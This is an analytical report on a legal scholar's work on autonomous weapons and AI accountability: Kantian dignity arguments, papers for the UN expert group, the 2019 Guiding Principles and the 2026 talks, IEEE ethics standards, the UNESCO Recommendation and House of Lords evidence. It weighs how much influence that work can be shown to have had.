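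Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, supports a ban and agrees that autonomous weapons violate dignity, but objects that they are not unique in this and that people mean too many different things by the word. Sharkey cites a South Korean university whose president promised it would not do research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. It was unclear what else the promise excluded. Sharkey would therefore use dignity only alongside other arguments, and finds arguments about the weapons' technical failings more convincing.

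Rosert and Sauer take nearly the opposite view. They reply that the law already relies on other vague terms, such as "civilian" and "proportionality". They also think dignity is a safer basis for a ban, because engineers may one day build a weapon that can distinguish civilians from soldiers. They cite surveys in which 55% of Americans and 71% of Germans opposed autonomous weapons or giving AI control of weapons. Such opposition is a good reason for campaigners to talk about dignity, but it doesn't establish that the argument is sound.

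In *Killed by Robot or Human* (2025), Perišić, a law professor at the University of Rijeka in Croatia, draws on Ulgen's 2016 paper for the claims that people have intrinsic worth, that killing by algorithm treats them as objects, and that one-sided use of these weapons makes people unequal. Perišić finds merit on both sides of the continuing disagreement but thinks dignity is too diffuse a concept to be the main reason for a complete ban.

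### What depends on the technology

Some of Ulgen's premises are about what machines can do. The 2017 paper says that machines cannot assess a situation, deliberate, use discretion or pull back at the last minute, and that they break their rules only when they malfunction or are badly programmed.

These claims no longer hold for AI in general. By 2026, language models can weigh competing considerations, notice that information is missing and refuse instructions. Ulgen's prison example no longer distinguishes human judgment from what a machine can produce. Given the official's statement, a current model can point out that a list of requirements does not prove how a prison treats its inmates, and ask for inspection reports.

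A machine may still be unable to judge well in battle. A weapon may run much simpler software, it may have seconds to act on poor sensor data, and the enemy will try to deceive it. But these difficulties vary with the setting. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) gives the example of a system that defends a ship against attacking aircraft, which is much easier to keep within the law than one that hunts individual combatants in a crowded city. If the aircraft have pilots, Ulgen's argument from dignity would still forbid the system from deciding to fire, even to save the ship's crew.

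Ulgen could say that a model which writes out reasons still has no free will and does not care about the person it may kill. Better performance would not refute this. But Ulgen's account of dignity makes this reply harder to defend, because it requires only the capacity for reason, so that it includes people who reason badly or not at all. Ulgen concedes in the 2017 paper that AI might meet this standard through its potential, but objects that the standard is too low to make a machine predictable. Predictability is a technical matter, however, and may improve. Ulgen would need to explain why potential gives moral standing to a human being but not to a machine.

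The premise about accountability depends less on technology. For Ulgen, holding a wrongdoer to account treats people as equal members of a moral community, and people do not accept machines as members. Even a weapon that never made a mistake could not answer to a victim's family. But Ulgen also says in the 2017 paper that the humans who design and deploy a machine remain responsible for it. If a commander answers for every attack, the family has someone to hold to account, although that person may never have considered the individual who died.

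Perišić proposes that a human should always be able to approve or reject a target, even if a machine selected it. This fits Ulgen's exception for systems that track and identify. But it would put an army at a disadvantage, because some of these systems process data too quickly for a person to check their decisions in time.

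## What has Ulgen done as an adviser, and what influence can be shown?

Ulgen has presented their views on human responsibility to several bodies that write or recommend rules for AI: the UN talks on autonomous weapons, UNESCO, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the UK Parliament. Records confirm much of this participation, but it is harder to show that any of these bodies changed a text because of Ulgen. The strongest claims of influence come from Ulgen's own university.

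### The papers for the UN talks

The University of Nottingham calls Ulgen "Academic Legal Expert" to the Group of Governmental Experts. The title probably describes an academic who attends and offers advice rather than an official appointee. The Group consists of state delegations, and only states take part in its decisions, but many outsiders attend its meetings. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a ban, notes that this openness is unusual for a UN group of this kind. The *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists Birmingham City University among 27 "entities", with Harvard Law School and the RAND Corporation. Ulgen was not one of the nine invited specialists the Group heard from that year.

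Ulgen wrote two papers for the 2018 meetings. "Definition and Regulation of LAWS" (24 pages) is dated 5 April, four days before the first session, and "Command Responsibility and LAWS" (ten pages) is dated 22 August, five days before the second. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will lists the first paper on its page *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, alongside papers by campaigners and other academics and separately from the governments' working papers. Neither paper is in the Group of Governmental Experts' official record of the documents it considered.

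Ulgen drew on both papers in the 2019 article on the Geneva Conventions. The article cites the first for its definition of autonomous weapons by their functions. That definition covers weapons that remove people from the decision to use lethal force, whether fully or only "to some extent".

Ulgen's definition is broad. One of the narrower proposals before the Group covered only machines that fight without an operator taking part. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets by itself, while a crew watches and can stop it, would fall under Ulgen's definition but not the narrower one. Its breadth makes it harder for states to avoid regulation by keeping a nominal operator. But it also covers defensive systems that many armies already use, so a treaty based on it would have to specify which autonomous weapons remain lawful.

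The article cites the second paper in its discussion of commanders. In that paper, Ulgen argues that a commander who orders the use of a weapon, knowing that it cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, has failed in the duty to prevent breaches of the law. A court could then blame the commander for choosing the weapon, even if nobody could have predicted its particular mistake.

### Did Ulgen shape the Guiding Principles?

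According to the University of Nottingham, Ulgen's work was "instrumental in influencing" the Group, "culminating in the adoption of the 2019 Guiding Principles". Peys (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, dates the eleven principles to November 2019. States had already affirmed ten of them as "possible guiding principles" at the end of August 2018, and the eleventh, on how people and machines interact, came in 2019.

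Some of the principles resemble positions that Ulgen took in the 2019 article and in the work on Kant:

| Ulgen's position | What the principles contain |
|---|---|
| People must answer for what a weapon does | The same view: accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" |
| People must exercise judgment throughout a weapon's life | A weaker version: states should consider human responsibility across the whole life cycle |
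| States need repeated weapons reviews and some international monitoring | A duty to review new weapons, but no monitoring |
| Commanders' "subordinates" should include designers and manufacturers | Accountability for developing weapons, but no wider definition of subordinates |
| Machines must not decide to kill people | No ban and no mention of human dignity |

The first two rows are the best case for Ulgen's influence, but many other people held the same views. According to Ulgen's own article, states generally agreed in November 2017, about five months before Ulgen's first paper, that human agency must remain part of the law of war. During 2018 Britain submitted a paper on human control over the development of weapons and the choice of targets, while France and the United States wrote about how people and machines should interact. The Group's chair used a slide that divided a weapon's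 life into stages, from political direction and research to use and later assessment. The Group may also have influenced Ulgen, whose 2019 article cites the Group's 2018 report.

States did not adopt the more distinctive proposals. Some participants in the Group worried that checking another country's weapons reviews could amount to interference in its national affairs. Under another principle, states should consider how these technologies could help them comply with the law. This is closer to the American argument that autonomy can have humanitarian benefits.

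A weapon that delegations discussed in 2018 shows how far the principles are from Ulgen's position. Its crew fires an artillery shell at an area they have chosen, and the shell releases two smaller munitions that cannot be called back. Each scans a circle 200 metres across for a tank and destroys itself if it finds none. Two states had approved the weapon in legal reviews, and it had been in service for fifteen years. Its defender argued that its precision made it less destructive over a wide area than ordinary explosive shells. A state could accept all the principles and keep the weapon, since an officer is accountable for firing it. Ulgen's argument from dignity would seem to forbid it, because sensors select which tank to hit and there are usually people inside.

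The documents therefore show that Ulgen contributed to the debate and that states agreed with some of Ulgen's general views, but not that Ulgen's work was "instrumental". Better evidence would be a delegate's statement crediting one of the papers, or a draft revised to include a paper's wording.

### The UN talks in 2026

The wording on responsibility reappears in the GGE's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the draft that states took into their final year of talks under the Group's mandate. The draft also calls for states to give operators controls they can understand, clear instructions, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. These measures address some of the practical worries that Ulgen and others have raised about operators who cannot exercise real judgment.

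In March, Le Poidevin's *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026) reported that 128 states were discussing a non-binding text on lethal autonomous weapons that might lead to negotiations on prohibitions and regulations. The states reached agreement on 5 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) said the agreed text defines the weapons and is a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

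The CCW's Review Conference then had to decide what to do with it in November. By the middle of the week, 98 states wanted binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference also worked by consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and rejected the word "negotiate" on the last. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

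The Group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, notes that the Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

The main obstacle to new law, opposition from governments, has changed little since Ulgen's first paper. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recorded in April 2018 that France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States all rejected negotiations on new law. An academic paper may help delegates define a weapon or draft a principle, but a government can still veto the result.

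### Responsibility across a system's life

Ulgen extended the idea of responsibility at every stage to AI more generally in *A human-centric and lifecycle approach to legal responsibility for AI*, which the University of Nottingham lists as a 2021 article in *Communications Law*. Under a lifecycle approach, people can be held responsible at any stage from the first design decision to the system's use and repair, instead of blaming only the last person who touched the system or treating the system itself as the wrongdoer.

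Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The developers built it using only adults' records, and the hospital's managers did not test it on children. The software gives a very sick child a low ranking, and a nurse follows it. An inquiry that looked only at the final decision would blame the nurse. A lifecycle inquiry would also examine whether the developers warned the hospital about the missing records and why the managers skipped the test. The nurse might still be at fault, for example if the child's symptoms were obvious.

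When control is spread over several stages, each person can blame somebody else. The answer from the 2018 UN discussions was that people remain accountable at every stage, so spreading control does not dilute responsibility. That is a sensible aim, but it gives courts no method for dividing the blame. Civil courts can order several parties to share the cost of an injury. Criminal courts generally have to find a particular person at fault, and a series of small oversights may leave nobody guilty of a serious crime. The lifecycle approach is therefore easier to use for compensation than for punishment.

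Ulgen's 2020 conference paper, *User Rights and Adaptive A/IS*, is about autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS) that change their behaviour as they learn about their users or surroundings. Ulgen argued that somebody must assess such a system's effect on users' rights before release, even if it works as designed and gives users a good experience. For instance, a tutoring program might keep a pupil happy by offering easier and easier exercises, and so deny the pupil the chance to take a harder course. Testing whether pupils like the program would not reveal this. The proposal resembles the legal review of new weapons, but applies to civilian products.

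Checks before release are also less reliable for an adaptive system, because it may later behave differently from the version the assessors saw. Ulgen had already called for repeated reviews of weapons that learn, and the same reasoning would apply to the tutoring program.

### Engineering standards

The IEEE is a professional association that publishes technical standards, most of them voluntary. Ulgen worked on two of its standards on ethics, both published in 2021, and on a related certification programme.

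The first, IEEE 7000, came out on 15 September and sets out a process for engineers to address ethical concerns as they design a system. They ask the people the system may affect what matters to them, rank those values, and turn them into design requirements. If residents of a care home say they value privacy, the makers of a care robot might require its camera to switch off in bathrooms. According to the University of Nottingham, Ulgen drafted legal principles and ethical values that apply to engineers, programmers and companies. The process does not guarantee a good outcome, since a company can consult people carefully and still rank their values badly.

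IEEE 7007, published on 12 November, is an "ontological standard" for robots and automated systems. In computing, an ontology is a precise vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them, often in a form that software can use. A simplified ontology might define an "ethical violation" as an act by which an agent breaks a norm that applies to it. Engineers would then have to specify who or what counts as an agent, which norms apply and what would break them. This helps lawyers and programmers notice when they are using the same word differently, though they can still disagree about which norms are right.

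There is better evidence of Ulgen's contribution to IEEE 7007 than to the UN principles. Ulgen wrote two journal articles about the standard with other people who worked on it, the first with eight co-authors and the second with ten. The university reports that the IEEE's standards association gave Ulgen its 2021 Emerging Technology Award for work on the standard. Given the number of co-authors, the credit seems to belong to a group, although the university writes in its profile that Ulgen "drafted the first global standard".

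Ulgen also chairs the group of experts on accountability in the IEEE's ethics certification programme, in which an assessor checks a particular system against a list of requirements. The university says that Ulgen led the drafting of the requirements on human responsibility and accountability, which it calls the world's first of their kind. This is probably Ulgen's most direct way of putting theory into practice, because a company has to satisfy an assessor to get the certificate. Its effect depends on how many companies apply and whether they include those with the most harmful systems.

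### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021, with the support of 193 countries. The University of Nottingham says that Ulgen "contributed to the work of" the expert group behind it, on the responsibility and accountability of "AI actors", the people and organisations involved with a system during its life. It is unclear from this whether Ulgen was a member of the group or advised it from outside.

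The final text is closer to Ulgen's views than the Guiding Principles are. It says that AI actors should always be ultimately responsible for decisions based on an AI system, according to their role in the system's life cycle, and that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. But many experts and governments worked on the text, so the resemblance alone does not show what Ulgen contributed. The Recommendation is not legally binding, and a government that accepted its general rule on life and death could still oppose a weapons treaty in Geneva.

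### Evidence to Parliament

Ulgen has submitted written evidence to two House of Lords committees. Such committees invite submissions from the public, so sending one does not mean the committee sought out the author or accepted the argument.

The first submission, dated 11 October 2017, went to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In *The ethical implications of developing and using artificial intelligence and robotics*, Ulgen (2017) asked whether AI needs new moral rules, who is responsible when it causes harm, and whether anyone should use it to end human life. Ulgen compared machines generating their own rules with people and machines generating rules together, and distinguished human will from "machine will", which is central to Ulgen's Kantian argument. In its April 2018 report, the committee criticised Britain's definition of autonomous weapons as out of step with other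 countries' and asked the government to change it, but the government refused.

Ulgen sent evidence to a second committee, on AI in weapon systems, in April 2023. Hers was one of nearly 70 written submissions, and the committee also heard 35 witnesses, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee wanted Britain to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, help secure an international agreement and keep human control at every stage from design to use. It also wanted a ban on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

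Ulgen had argued for human control throughout a weapon's life, and the committee also shared Ulgen's concern about weapons that keep learning. It asked ministers to show that they had an effective way to review such weapons, including a threshold for requiring a new review. This agreement is weak evidence that Ulgen influenced the committee, because it received so many submissions and similar ideas were already common at the UN.

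In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (February 2024), the UK Government agreed that responsibility cannot pass to machines and promised "meaningful human control" throughout a system's life. But it again declined to adopt a definition. It feared that campaigners would use one as the starting point for a ban, which it called a threat to British defence interests during the war in Ukraine.

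Ministers also used the lifecycle idea to argue against the committee's definition, which they said looked at what a weapon could do at one stage and ignored the controls people might apply at others. In their view, a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city, as long as people had tested it, set its limits and trained its operators. They traced this approach to Britain's own papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2020.

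This is a problem for Ulgen, who wants people to exercise judgment both before and during an attack. If a state can add up control over a weapon's whole life, careful design might seem to make up for having nobody decide at the moment of killing. Ulgen's lifecycle approach explains why engineers and officials share responsibility, but the separate argument from dignity is needed to explain why their work cannot replace a human decision to attack.

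### Decisions in a split second

In 2023 Ulgen won an APEX award, a Royal Society grant for interdisciplinary research, to lead "Responsibility for human-AI split-second decision-making" (ROUTE). The project concerns cases in which a person makes the final decision but has almost no time to think.

An air defence officer might have eight seconds to accept or reject a computer's warning that an approaching aircraft is hostile. If the officer accepts it and the aircraft turns out to be a passenger jet, it may be unfair to hold the officer fully responsible, because there was no time to check the warning and rejecting a correct one could have led to the crew's deaths. The people who designed the warning system, or decided that eight seconds was enough, may deserve more of the blame. A rule that a human must approve every attack would not solve this problem, because the officer did approve this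 attack.

By March 2025 the University of Nottingham's list of Ulgen's publications contained no paper identified as a result of the project.
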